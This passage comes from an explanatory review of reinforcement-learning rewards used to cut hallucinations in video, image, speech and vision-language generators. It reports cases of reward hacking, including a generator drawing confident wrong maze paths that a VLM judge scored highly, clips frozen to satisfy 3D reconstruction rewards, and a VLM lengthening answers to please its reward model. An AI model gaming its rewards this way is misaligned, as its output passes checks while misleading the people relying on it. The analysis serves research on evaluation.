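The other measures didn't reveal the problem either. All five improved when Le and colleagues trained on the rule alone, including overlap, which PISA uses to measure object permanence. The problem was visible in the clips and in the drop in average flow. Counting the frames in which the tracker still finds the object would test for it more directly.

### Beyond the training range

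Le and colleagues also tested the model on 5,000 simulated clips with higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and altered friction, which the reward training hadn't covered. Compared with fine-tuning, NewtonRewards lowered the position error from 0.130 to 0.121 and the acceleration error from 6.15 to 5.16. The average improvement over the five measures was 8.6%. But the model trained with NewtonRewards was still less accurate on these clips than the fine-tuned model had been on familiar ones, where the position error was 0.110 and the acceleration error was 3.32.

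The benefit almost disappeared on real footage. On PISA's 361 real clips, Le and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a position error of 0.172. NewtonRewards reduced it by about 1%, to 0.170, and reduced the acceleration error by 1.4%. Li and colleagues had measured a position error of 0.175 for Open-Sora before physics training and 0.076 after fine-tuning it on their own simulations. The two teams may have run the test differently, but the gap suggests that the choice of simulated videos matters much more than the reward. PISA's simulations matched the camera heights and distances in the real footage, whereas NewtonBench-60K uses a fixed side view.

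Several requirements limit the method's use. It trains with reward gradients, so every program that measures the clip has to be differentiable. The appearance term needs a simulated version of each training scene, which is feasible for a box on a ramp but not for most prompts. A moving camera would add optical flow across the whole picture. The experiments cover only single rigid objects under steady forces. A collision breaks the constant-acceleration rule even when the generator depicts the collision correctly.

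### Collisions and real reference clips

In *PhysRVG*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on collisions, pendulums, falls and rolling objects by comparing its clips with real and video-game footage. The generator receives the first five frames of a clip and continues it. Those frames show the object's speed, so its path is much less ambiguous than it would be from a single picture, and comparing the result with one correct path is fairer.

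A person marks the object in the first frame, and a program tracks it through both clips. The reward is the negative of the average distance between the two paths, so a steady but incorrect acceleration lowers the reward. Zhang and colleagues train with GRPO, so the tracker doesn't have to be differentiable.

With this reward, the generator first learned to generate mostly simple straight-line motion and avoid complicated collisions. A collision lasts only a few frames, so errors in those frames add little to the clip's average error. Zhang and colleagues therefore detect collisions from sudden changes in acceleration, then give those frames triple weight and the neighbouring frames double weight. Their example clips show better collisions with this weighting, but the average path error fell only from 15.4 to 15.0 pixels.

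On hard scenes, all 20 clips in a group may be poor, which leaves GRPO little to reinforce. If the group's average error exceeds a threshold, training therefore adds the ordinary loss on the real clip, which shows the generator a motion it hasn't managed to produce.

On about 50 held-out clips, the path error was 46.3 pixels after fine-tuning, 17.3 after adding GRPO and 15.0 with the extra loss on hard scenes. The reward stage contributed far more than it did in PISA. This may be partly because the fine-tuning stage used about ten million mostly general clips, while the reward stage focused on roughly 650 clips of the motions in the test. The test also measures the same distance that the generator was trained to reduce.

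The trained generator still hallucinated where the reward didn't apply. Some balls changed colour after a collision, and in one clip an extra ball appeared when the original turned. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the reward, which depends only on the path of the marked object. A generator can reproduce that path perfectly while the rest of the scene changes.

### People, smoke and fire

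More complicated motion needs more than one measurement. *PhyMotion* (2026) scores the movement of people in generated videos with several physical measures. When used alone, each measure mainly improved the aspect of movement it covered, and none gave the best overall result. The combined reward took 2.8 seconds per video to compute, but slowed training by only 7% because it ran alongside other work, compared with 35% for the human-preference score HPSv3.

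Smoke and fire have no outline to follow and no single path to compare with a reference. In *FluidGen*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had the generator produce each video together with a velocity field, which gives the speed and direction of the fluid at every pixel. They first fine-tuned the generator on about 35,000 clips, of which 13,125 were simulations with known velocities. They then generated four clips per scene, scored them and used DPO to make the generator favour the highest-scoring clip over the lowest.

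Eleven of the reward's thirteen parts are calculations on the velocity field. They check, for example, whether the flow carries swirls along consistently and whether energy is divided between large and small eddies as in real turbulence. These checks are less independent than tracking a ball, because the generator produces the velocities being scored. The generator could raise much of the reward by producing a more convincing velocity field without making the visible smoke move more realistically. Training the two outputs together makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

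Fine-tuning again produced most of the measured gain. On 15 sequences of real fluids, it reduced the Fréchet video distance from 569.7 to 192.1. These sequences came from the same collection as 15,570 of the training clips, so the scenes were of a familiar type. After DPO, the distance was slightly worse, at 199.2. Zheng and colleagues report livelier flames and finer detail after DPO, and on clips made from 20 other pictures, it raised the image quality score from 0.428 to 0.463. But that score is calculated one frame at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the smoke moves more like real smoke.

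## Maze paths and 3D geometry as checkable targets

The software that draws a maze can also compute the best route through it, so a reward can compare the path in a generated video with a known solution. Newton's laws can't provide this check because they constrain how a ball accelerates but not which way it should go.

### Reading a path from the frames

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, trained a video generator on such puzzles. The generator receives a picture of a maze with an agent, such as a coloured ball, at the start, and has to produce a 193-frame video of the agent travelling to the goal. The five types of puzzle are regular grids, mazes with curved paths, 3D mazes, fields of traps, and Sokoban, in which the agent pushes boxes. Hallucination is easy to define here because the video contradicts its first frame if a wall disappears or the ball passes through one.

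The researchers started from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open model, in a version already fine-tuned on videos of solved mazes. They then trained it with GRPO, using eight clips per maze. A tracking program follows the agent from frame to frame, and the reward compares its steps with the best route:

R = 0.3·E + 0.5·P + 0.2·F

E is 1 if every step matches the best route and 0 otherwise. P is the share of the route that the agent completes before its first wrong step. F is the average share of background pixels that still match the first frame, so it falls if the maze changes.

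Suppose the best route is right, right, down, down, right. One clip goes right, right, down and then turns into a dead end, so P is 3/5. Another clip goes wrong after the first step, so P is 1/5. If the maze stays intact in both, the rewards are 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.50 and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.30. If E were the only reward, both clips would get zero and there would be nothing to reinforce. With partial credit, GRPO makes the longer correct start more likely even though neither clip solves the maze.

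### A judge that rewarded wrong paths

Liu and colleagues also tried having a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, score whether each video solved the maze. The table gives results on regular mazes.

| Training | Best route followed exactly | Goal reached | Average share of route correct before first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| GRPO on the VLM's score | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
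| GRPO on exact matches only | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| GRPO on exact matches and partial credit | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Training on the VLM's score made the generator much worse. If the test set had 72 mazes, as the percentages suggest, the generator followed the best route in 8 of them, down from 24, a drop of more than three standard errors. According to Liu and colleagues, the generator learned to show the agent moving smoothly and confidently along plausible but wrong paths, and the VLM gave these videos high scores. In one example with visible glitches, the VLM reported no glitches and gave the maximum score of 1.0.

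Gemini's verdicts on object motion were also lenient, but they probably still favoured good clips. A judge that responds to smooth movement may not favour correct paths. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small model from early 2025, so a stronger VLM might follow the path better.

### Counting the successes in a group

Rewarding only exact matches raised the exact-match rate from 33.3% to 58.3%. Adding partial credit solved only about two more mazes out of 72, a difference with a standard error of about eight percentage points. These figures don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that the exact-match reward brought limited improvement over fine-tuning because most clips received no reward.

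The number of successes per group explains why the strict reward worked. If the generator solves a maze with probability p, a group of eight clips contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. At the fine-tuned model's success rate of 33.3%, this probability is 96%, and almost no groups consist entirely of successes. So although two-thirds of the clips receive no reward, nearly every group has a success to reinforce and failures to compare it with. The true share of such groups is lower because mazes differ in difficulty. If the model always solved a third of the mazes and never solved the others, no group would contain both outcomes.

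Partial credit should matter more when successes are rare. In Sokoban, the fine-tuned model matched the best route only 4.2% of the time, so about 29% of groups would contain a success. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned only on easy regular mazes solved none of the easy test mazes exactly, although it got 40% of the way on average before its first error. GRPO with the combined reward raised its exact-match rate to 87.5%. Partial credit probably made this possible, but Liu and colleagues don't report a run without it.

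Partial credit can't replace the initial fine-tuning, though. When the researchers applied GRPO directly to the original model, it still solved no mazes exactly and completed only 4% of the route on average before its first error.

A reward just for reaching the goal has a different weakness, which is that a direct route and a long detour earn the same reward. The fine-tuned model already reached the goal in 76% of regular mazes, so it had plenty of successes to reward, but Liu and colleagues say that the model trained this way took very roundabout routes. They also say partial credit alone worked much better than either all-or-nothing reward, but they give no figures for these two runs.

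### From one maze to another

The table compares the fine-tuned model with the version trained on the combined reward.

| Puzzle | Best route followed exactly | Goal reached | Background unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% → 61.1% | 76.4% → 75.0% | 91.2% → 94.1% |
| Curved paths | 56.9% → 47.9% | 69.4% → 69.7% | 98.1% → 98.1% |
| Traps | 38.9% → 90.3% | 100% → 100% | 93.3% → 94.9% |
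| 3D maze | 65.3% → 94.4% | 100% → 100% | 95.7% → 95.6% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% → 30.6% | 69.4% → 68.1% | 94.1% → 73.0% |

The trained model reached the goal about as often as before, so it mainly learned to take better routes. It did worse on curved paths, though only by about one standard error.

In Sokoban, the model solved more puzzles but also changed much more of the background. The total reward still rose because, with the weights used, the improvement in the agent's path added about 0.09 and the damage to the background subtracted only 0.04. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a maze reward that multiplies two scores, one for whether a path connects the start to the goal and one that penalizes wall violations. A low score on either reduces the whole reward. In this version, any connected path that doesn't cross walls can score well, even if it isn't the best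 route.

Liu and colleagues' model was trained only on easy mazes, and its skills carried over unevenly to hard ones. It solved 91.7% of hard 3D mazes exactly, compared with 4.2% after fine-tuning alone. The rate rose from 0% to 29.2% on hard regular mazes but fell from 54.2% to 20.8% on hard mazes with curved paths.

New textures produced similarly mixed results. The model solved 79.2% of 3D mazes in unfamiliar textures, well above the fine-tuned model's 43.1% and 50.0% on the two textures tested. But for trap fields its success rate dropped from 90.3% in the familiar texture to zero. (The paper prints identical results for both unfamiliar textures in every type of puzzle, so one set may be a copying error.)

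Training on one puzzle type transferred very little to others. A model trained on 3D mazes solved 94.4% of them exactly, but only 6.9% of mazes with curved paths and none of the regular mazes. It apparently learned to solve one kind of puzzle rather than to plan routes in general.

Liu and colleagues also report better navigation videos for a four-legged robot, with an average position error roughly half that of the original model. They trained the robot model with a separate reward, so this result isn't evidence that maze training carries over. The reward measures how closely a network's descriptions of the generated frames match its descriptions of a recorded drive to the target, with extra weight on the first and last frames.

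### Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

Most prompts have no correct path or recording to compare with. *World-R1* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the fact that all frames in a video of a solid scene should show the same three-dimensional arrangement. If the camera pans past a kitchen cabinet and back, and the cabinet has vanished, no single arrangement can account for every frame.

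To check this, Depth Anything 3, a network pre-trained to recover geometry from pictures, converts the clip into a cloud of soft coloured blobs in 3D space and estimates the path of the camera. The reward then adds three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- For reconstruction, a program renders the cloud from the estimated camera path and compares the result with the original frames. If the cabinet vanished halfway through, the render can't match both halves of the clip.
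- For camera control, it compares the estimated path with the movement that the prompt requested, such as "push in" or "orbit left".
- For structure, it renders the cloud from a new viewpoint, and Qwen3-VL grades the picture from 0 to 9. A building that looked solid from the front may turn out to be as flat as a piece of stage scenery.

A fourth score, from HPSv3, rates the look of individual frames. Wang and colleagues used these scores to train two sizes of the text-to-video model Wan 2.1 with GRPO. They also gave the starting noise a pattern that moves to match the requested camera movement.

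The VLM's score is meant to catch errors that aren't visible from the original viewpoint. Without it, reconstruction accuracy fell slightly, from 27.6 to 26.9 decibels, and the average VBench score, which measures general quality, fell from 85.2 to 83.7. The VBench drop was larger than when either of the other two 3D scores was removed.

The VLM is instructed to give low marks for a static camera and full marks only for a steady orbit around the scene. This discourages motionless clips but conflicts with some of the training prompts, which ask for a fixed camera or a simple pan. A clip that follows such a prompt can lose marks for structure while gaining them for camera control.

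### What improved

Wang and colleagues measured consistency by reconstructing each clip and computing the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the render and the original. A tenfold drop in squared error raises this ratio by 10 decibels. The ratio rose from 17.4 to 27.6 decibels for the small model and from 19.8 to 27.7 for the large one.

Part of that gain may come from better camera control. For this test, the researchers rendered each scene along the camera path given in the prompt, which the original models often failed to follow. A clip with flawless geometry could therefore score badly if its camera moved the wrong way.

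Other evidence also suggests that the geometry did improve, though it doesn't show by how much. A measure of agreement between views, computed without the reconstruction, rose from 0.974 to 0.989 for the small model and from 0.963 to 0.993 for the large one. In a blind comparison with 25 participants and 30 prompts, people preferred the trained models' geometry 92% of the time and their videos overall 86% of the time.

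On VBench, the small model's scores for aesthetics and image quality rose, while background consistency fell slightly, from 97.3 to 96.7. Wang and colleagues don't report Dynamic Degree, VBench's measure of how many clips contain substantial motion, even though a 3D reward might reduce it.

### A known answer and an estimated one

The maze reward compares the video with a solution that is certain to be correct, so the main source of error is the tracker losing the agent. But the reward works only where a program can compute the answer, and it checks little beyond the agent's path and the background pixels.

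The 3D reward works for many more prompts because it needs no reference video. But it depends on a trained network that can misestimate the depth of a wall or the movement of the camera, and a generator can learn to exploit those errors. Even perfect measurements would show only that the frames agree with each other. For example, a chair with five legs passes the reconstruction check if the same five legs appear from every side.

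To validate their consistency measure, Wang and colleagues asked 20 people to compare 30 pairs of videos. People agreed with the measure 91.17% of the time, which matches 547 of 600 individual votes. This is good evidence for using the measure to compare finished models, but weaker evidence for training on a similar one, because training can push a model toward clips on which the measure and people disagree.

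### Still clips are easy to reconstruct

If neither the camera nor anything in the scene moves, every frame is the same. The reconstruction can then match the video perfectly as a flat image, even if the scene is impossible. A walking dog causes the opposite problem. It is in a different place in each frame, so the reconstruction contains several overlapping dogs and matches none of the frames well. The generator can avoid this error by keeping the dog still.

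*WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this incentive is by training Wan2.2-TI2V-5B to produce clips that a 3D reconstruction could reproduce, then adding remedies one at a time. The table shows results on 100 test images. The error covers only the static parts of the scene, and lower is better.

| Reward | Reconstruction error | Dynamic Degree | Subject moves as intended |
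|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.63 | 63% |
| Reconstruction of the whole frame | 0.022 | 0.24 | 18% |
| Whole frame, plus camera motion | 0.027 | 0.64 | 22% |
| Reconstruction without the subject | 0.022 | 0.42 | 55% |
| Without the subject, plus camera motion | 0.026 | 0.70 | 64% |
| Without the subject, plus camera motion and a VLM's checklist | 0.026 | 0.72 | 85% |

Rewarding reconstruction of the whole frame nearly halved the error but removed most of the motion. A penalty for too little camera movement restored Dynamic Degree, but the people, animals and vehicles in the clips stayed mostly frozen. Dynamic Degree measures overall motion, so camera movement can raise it even when the subjects barely move.

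He and colleagues used a tracker to exclude the subject from both the reconstruction and the comparison, so that it could move. A VLM then answered yes-or-no questions written for each image, such as whether a walking bear visibly moved its limbs and whether its fur kept the same colour. The 85% in the last row comes from the same kind of questions as the reward, so it may be inflated. A geometric measure that the training didn't use also improved, falling from 0.463 to 0.321. Greater consistency therefore doesn't require less motion, provided that the reward treats the subject and the background differently.

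*World-R1* addresses the same risk by periodically switching off the 3D reward. After every 100 training steps, the model trains on about 500 prompts for lively scenes, such as fire or moving crowds, with only the visual appeal score as its reward. Wang and colleagues found that without these phases, reconstruction accuracy rose slightly, from 27.6 to 27.9 decibels, but the average VBench score fell from 85.2 to 82.6. They attribute this to overly rigid or nearly static clips.

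It's unclear whether these precautions fully preserve motion. When He and colleagues reproduced the method on two image-to-video models, Dynamic Degree fell from 0.63 to 0.56 on one and from 0.62 to 0.53 on the other. Each drop is about one standard error. Their version left out the camera-control score and the patterned starting noise, both of which encourage camera movement, so the full method probably loses less motion than theirs did.

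Rewards computed without reconstructing the scene can also suppress motion. *GeoFlow* (2026) combines a geometric score, based on depth and optical flow, with a score for whether each part of the scene keeps its identity over time. The geometric score alone largely preserved motion because it hardly penalizes objects that move independently of the camera. The identity score alone, which covers the whole picture, substantially reduced motion. But He and colleagues point out a drawback of using optical flow to find moving objects. A wall that warps also moves independently of the camera, so the method may treat it as a moving object and penalize the hallucination too little.

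## Rendered text, object counts and spoken words

A 3D reward has to estimate the scene it checks, but some prompts contain the correct answer. If a prompt asks for a shop sign reading OPEN, a text reader (a program that recognises letters in a picture) can transcribe the sign. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, an object detector can count them. If a prompt gives a speech generator a sentence to read aloud, a speech recogniser can transcribe the audio. In each case, a fixed rule can compare the result with the prompt.

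In each case, a second program converts the output back into the form of the request, so the reward needs no reference picture, human rating or opinion about quality. The second program doesn't receive the request, so the request can't bias its result.

### One wrong letter in four

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues used rewards of this kind to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model. For text, they had GPT-4o write about 20,000 training prompts, each with the exact words to display. The reward is

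R = max(1 − d/n, 0)

Here n is the number of characters requested, and d is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the text. If the requested text is OPEN and the picture shows OPFN, one replacement corrects it, so the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

With GRPO, the effect of that 0.75 depends on the other pictures in the group. If the other three score 1, 0.5 and 0, the group average is 0.56, so training makes OPFN more likely. Later, when the other three all read OPEN, the average is 0.94, so training makes OPFN less likely. Partial credit thus helps a model that spells poorly improve, without reinforcing near misses once it can spell the word correctly.

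Training raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%, measured as the average reward, which gives partial credit for text with errors. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, re-tested the released models on 200 of the test prompts with 32 pictures each. The average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92, while the share of pictures with exactly the right text rose from 19% to 64%. The other 36% must have averaged about 0.78, equivalent to roughly three wrong characters in a string of 15. For strings of 17 characters or more, the share of exact matches rose from 10% to 51%.

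The released version of the reward also has a gap, because it penalises missing letters but not necessarily invented ones. It ignores capitals and spaces, and gives full marks if the requested text appears anywhere in what the reader finds. If the requested text is OPEN, a sign reading REOPENED would score 1, and so would a correct OPEN surrounded by gibberish.

*Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024) reported an earlier, cruder version of this problem. A reward based on a text reader alone led the generator to draw several small copies of the same letter, so the researchers added a penalty based on the number of characters.

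Companies have adopted text rewards too. *TextRefine* (2026) lists Seedream 2.0 and 3.0, ByteDance's image generators, among the models trained with them.

### Counting and placing objects

For objects, Liu and colleagues used GenEval, a benchmark that checks pictures with an object detector. If the prompt asks for c objects and the detector finds ĉ, the counting reward is 1 − |c − ĉ|/c, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. The reward also gives partial credit for colours and positions. According to Zhang and Liu, the released code gives 0.75 to a picture that contains both requested objects in the wrong arrangement, and full marks only if the arrangement is right.

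The table shows how often pictures passed before and after training. The first column of results comes from Liu and colleagues. The other two come from Zhang and Liu, who applied a stricter rule to 553 prompts not used in training.

| Skill | Official rule | Strict rule | Prompts the original model solved at least once in 32 tries (strict rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% → 100% | 84% → 98% | 100% |
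| Two objects | 78% → 99% | 50% → 95% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% → 95% | 55% → 94% | 99% |
| Colours | 81% → 92% | 71% → 89% | 96% |
| Position | 24% → 99% | 16% → 94% | 69% |
| Colours of two objects | 52% → 86% | 37% → 79% | 90% |
| Overall | 63% → 95% | 51% → 91% | 92% |

Except on counting prompts, the official rule accepts any picture with at least the requested number of objects, so a picture of two dogs passes when the prompt asked for one. The strict rule requires the exact number. About 13% of the original model's pictures passed only the official rule because they had surplus objects. An unrequested object is a hallucination, so the strict rule is the better measure here. The training reward also required exact numbers, and after training less than 3% of pictures passed only the official rule for this reason.

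The skills carried over to prompts unlike those in training. When Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, the overall score rose from 64% to 90%. A model trained to draw two to four objects improved from 13% to 48% on prompts for five or six.

### Better odds or a new skill

In theory, a KL-penalised reward mostly amplifies what a generator can already produce. Zhang and Liu tested how far this holds by giving the original model 32 attempts at each prompt.

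For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, the original model already produced a correct picture at least once for 347 of 353 prompts. Training mostly made those successes more frequent. One picture from the trained model matched the best of 4 to 10 from the original. Using the same detector to pick the best of eight pictures from the original model recovered 90% of the training gain on all skills except position. A developer could therefore get most of that improvement without training, but would have to generate eight pictures for every request.

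On position, by contrast, the original model never solved 31 of the prompts in 32 attempts, while the trained model solved them 93% of the time. Even with 128 attempts per prompt, the original model solved 89% of position prompts at least once, a smaller share than the trained model solved on a single attempt.

One of the 31 prompts asked for a dog to the right of a tie. The original model kept drawing a dog wearing the tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures, but never in the requested arrangement. After training, 29 of 32 pictures were correct.

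The improvement on such prompts must have come from successes on others. Zhang and Liu suggest that words such as "left of" had little effect on the original model's output. When it drew both objects in a left or right prompt, it arranged them correctly only 21% of the time. Successes on easier position prompts teach the network to follow those words, and the harder prompts improve too because the same network handles them all. Position prompts made up 41% of the training samples, so the network had many chances to learn this.

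Two results support their explanation. After training, the model's success rate on position prompts was about the same whether the original model had solved them often or never. On the other skills, the prompts with the lowest success rates before training also had the lowest rates afterwards. Zhang and Liu also ran a smaller training run on position prompts alone, leaving out 20 kinds of object. After 26,000 pictures, the model still almost always failed on prompts that the original model had never solved. After 78,000, its success rate on these prompts was 45% if both objects had appeared in training and 13% if at least one had not. The network therefore seems to learn arrangement partly object by object. However, this was a single run on one graphics card, and Liu and colleagues reached 84% on position prompts with unfamiliar objects.

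This is encouraging for reducing hallucination, because if a fault has the same cause across many prompts, feedback on prompts where the generator sometimes succeeds can also fix it on prompts where the generator always fails. Rendered text falls between the two patterns. The original model never wrote 42 of the 200 requested strings correctly in 32 attempts at each. The trained model wrote 37 of these 42 correctly at least once, but its average success rate across the 42 was 35%.

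The same detector scored the pictures and supplied the reward, and nobody checked these results with human raters.

### What the KL penalty protects

A picture can contain the right number of objects and still look bad. To check for this, Liu and colleagues generated pictures from a general set of prompts and scored them with DeQA, a model that rates visual quality and penalises distortion. The original model scored 4.07. Training on the detector's reward lowered the score to 4.01 with a KL penalty and 2.77 without it. Both versions reached 95% on GenEval, so their benchmark scores did not reflect the difference in quality. Training on the text reward gave quality scores of 4.06 with the penalty and 3.66 without it, and text accuracy of 92% and 93% respectively.

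The penalty slows training, but Liu and colleagues found that it isn't equivalent to stopping early. With enough training, the penalised model reaches the same reward as an unpenalised one and keeps its picture quality.

Zhang and Liu also compared results for individual prompts. After training without the penalty, every picture had a similar pale background, and different starting noise led to almost the same composition. The model scored more than ten percentage points below the original model on ten prompts, compared with one prompt after training with the penalty. For example, it drew "a white sandwich" correctly in 9 of 32 pictures before training, 27 after training with the penalty and 1 after training without it.

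The penalty can also keep a model drawing images that the detector rejects. The original model drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and rejected every time. The model trained with the penalty kept drawing the toy and scored 0 of 32, while the model trained without it switched to a real bear and scored 32 of 32. A viewer might well accept the toy, so the higher score reflects the detector's categories rather than the correction of an error viewers would recognize.

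The pictures lost some variety even with the penalty. The average difference between pictures generated from the same prompt fell by about a third, from 0.36 to 0.24, and it fell nearly as much among correct pictures alone. Liu and colleagues had claimed very little loss of diversity.

### Readers that complete the word

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, found that text-recognition models often read malformed letters as correct ones and skip badly blurred text. If the E in OPEN lacks its bottom stroke, it looks like an F, but a model that has learned which words are common may still read OPFN as OPEN. The reward is then 1 instead of 0.75.

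One test measured whether models could report about the right number of malformed characters in generated pictures. On English text, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.11. Three dedicated text-recognition programs scored zero, which is less surprising because they are built to output letters, not to report malformed ones.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a VLM on 1.4 million samples, some with malformed characters that people had marked and some with characters that a program had damaged by deleting, swapping or adding strokes. Its F1 score on English was 0.86. Their reward gives equal weight to two scores:

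R = 0.5·M + 0.5·Q

M measures how well the words match the request and, unlike the substring rule, also penalises surplus words. Q measures the shape of the letters and equals 1 minus five times the share of malformed characters, with a minimum of zero. If this reader flags the broken E in OPEN, M is 0.75, Q is zero because 5 × 1/4 exceeds 1, and the reward is about 0.38.

They compared this reward with an ordinary text-reader reward on Flux.1, an open image model. By their own reader's count, the share of malformed characters on a set of English prompts fell from 33% to 2.4% with the ordinary reward and 1.2% with the new one. The ordinary reward removed most malformed characters even though its reader wasn't designed to notice them, perhaps because a badly broken character is also hard to read. The score for matching the requested words rose from 0.34 to 0.60 with the ordinary reward and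 0.72 with the new one.

The reader that supplied the new reward also produced these scores, which favours that reward. But on three other benchmarks that used ordinary readers, the new reward was clearly better on two and tied on the third. The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on one of these benchmarks are harder to interpret, because the new reward scored 8.3 points higher than the ordinary reward with the ordinary reader but 7.8 points lower with the new reader. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ordinary readers overrate malformed text, but mistakes by their own reader could also explain the gap.

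### Text that has to last

Text in a video, such as the words on a sign, has to stay correct in every frame. Niemela and Toft (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Fix Text in AI-Generated Videos*, applied Flow-GRPO's text reward to several versions of the open video model Wan. Their article, published on a blog of the chip maker AMD, promotes training on AMD hardware and shows only a handful of example clips.

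The average reward rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 and from 0.32 to about 0.68 for the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2. But to save computing time, Niemela and Toft had the 14-billion-parameter models generate only one frame per prompt during training, so those models' rewards show better spelling in still pictures but don't show whether the text lasts through a clip.

The example clips suggest that some of the improvement carried over. For a spaceship meant to be marked "Mars Colony One", the original Wan 2.1 rendered MIARS CALLIONE in some frames and MIARS COUOONE in others, while the trained model rendered MARS COLLONY ONE. For a sign meant to read "Beware of Yetis", the original rendered BEWARE YO YETIS and the trained model rendered BEWARE YETIS. Both signs are two edits away from the 13 requested letters, so both would score about 0.85, although a reader would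 probably find the second much less strange.

Training also made some of Wan 2.1's clips worse. The yeti clip had visible distortions, and the camera hardly moved in several clips whose prompts asked for movement. Single-frame training may have discouraged camera movement, because a sign that the camera would reveal later earns no reward when there is only one frame. The larger Wan 2.2 kept its picture quality and camera movement, but its text improved less.

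Flow-GRPO's code can also train on whole clips, by default scoring every fourth frame, but it is hard to choose how to combine those scores. In a five-second clip at 16 frames per second, the text reader would check 20 frames. If a sign that should read OPEN flickers to OPFN for a quarter of a second, one frame's score drops to 0.75 and the average is still 0.99. Using the lowest score instead would reduce the reward to 0.75, but would give zero to a correct clip in which the camera reveals the sign halfway through. Averaging would give that clip only about 0.5. With either rule, the generator can raise its reward by showing the sign throughout the clip, even if the prompt didn't ask for that.

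Newer generators still make these errors. *VTR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text in generated video, shows a clip of about ten seconds from ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 that looks convincing but contains misspelled, repeated and illegible text. *VTR-Bench* also proposes a remedy that needs no training, in which one model directs the generation of still images and video, checks the results and tries again.

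### Spoken words

*VTR-Bench* counts errors by word rather than by letter, using the word error rate, a measure that is standard in speech recognition. It suits generated speech for the same reason. A speech generator hallucinates when it skips, repeats or invents words, and a recogniser's transcript can reveal all three. The rate is

WER = (S + D + I)/N

where S is the number of replaced words, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number of words in the text. Suppose the text is "take two tablets after meals". Skipping "two" gives an error rate of 1/5, or 20%. Saying "after" twice or adding "daily" at the end gives 20% as well. A reward of 1 − WER would therefore penalise invented words, but it would treat the missing "two" as no worse than the repeated "after", although only the first changes the dose.

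A transcript doesn't record whose voice it was, so if the generator is supposed to imitate a particular speaker, the reward needs a second score that compares the generated voice with a recording of that person.

*F5R-TTS* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to a flow model for speech. According to Liu and colleagues, its network predicts both an average velocity and how much the velocity should vary, whereas Flow-GRPO adds noise of a fixed strength. Developers have to retrain an existing model before using the *F5R-TTS* method.

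The extra work may help with prompts where every attempt fails. Zhang and Liu point out that a generator with fixed noise can't search more widely on such prompts. A speech model that sets its own variation could, in principle, try a wider range of readings for a sentence in which it always drops the same word.

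## Models that describe images and video

Vision-language models (VLMs) can describe things that a picture doesn't contain. For example, a VLM may mention a potted plant that isn't in a photograph of a living room, because living rooms often have one. VLMs also act as judges for generated video, so their hallucinations can produce wrong rewards.

### Captions and corrections

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, describe their model, LLaVA-RLHF, as the first VLM trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They started from LLaVA, an open VLM. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written LLaVA's 150,000 training conversations from captions and object positions, so some described things that weren't in the pictures.

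Sun's team collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. Crowdworkers read two answers to a question about a picture and picked the one with fewer hallucinations. If the answers tied, they picked the more helpful or less incorrect one. The team trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used its scores to train the VLM with PPO and a KL penalty.

The reward model was also a fine-tuned LLaVA, so it often missed the hallucinations it was supposed to penalise. The VLM learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model, but not the VLM, extra facts about each picture, usually five captions written by people. If an answer mentions a bus and none of the captions does, the reward model has a reason to lower the score even if it can't tell from the picture that there is no bus. But five captions don't list everything, so the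 reward model can mistake a true background detail for a hallucination.

The seven-billion-parameter version answered 96 questions chosen because LLaVA had hallucinated on them. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 6 by comparing them with a human answer and a list of what the picture contained. The scores averaged 1.8 before human feedback, 1.8 after training with the plain reward model and 2.1 after training with the one that used captions. The plain reward model had raised the score on a general test of helpfulness from 86.3 to 93.4, so ordinary human feedback made the answers more appealing without making them more accurate.

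The 0.3-point gain is small for 96 questions, and captions may not have caused all of it, because the full method also penalised long answers and wrong answers to questions with a known solution. Supervised training on better examples had already raised the score from 1.3 to 1.8.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct answers instead of ranking them. Ranking is hard when two long answers contain different mistakes, and it doesn't show which words were wrong. The annotators rewrote only the wrong parts of 1,400 answers from Muffin, another open VLM. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

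Each original answer and its corrected version form a preference pair for DPO. Yu and colleagues also changed how DPO calculates the likelihood of an answer y to a question x, so that the corrected words count more:

log π(y|x) = (1/N) · [Σ_unchanged log p + γ · Σ_corrected log p]

Here p is the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), γ is 5, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. If 6 of an answer's 60 tokens are corrections, they get 30/84, or 36%, of the weight instead of 10%. Dividing by N prevents longer answers from scoring higher.

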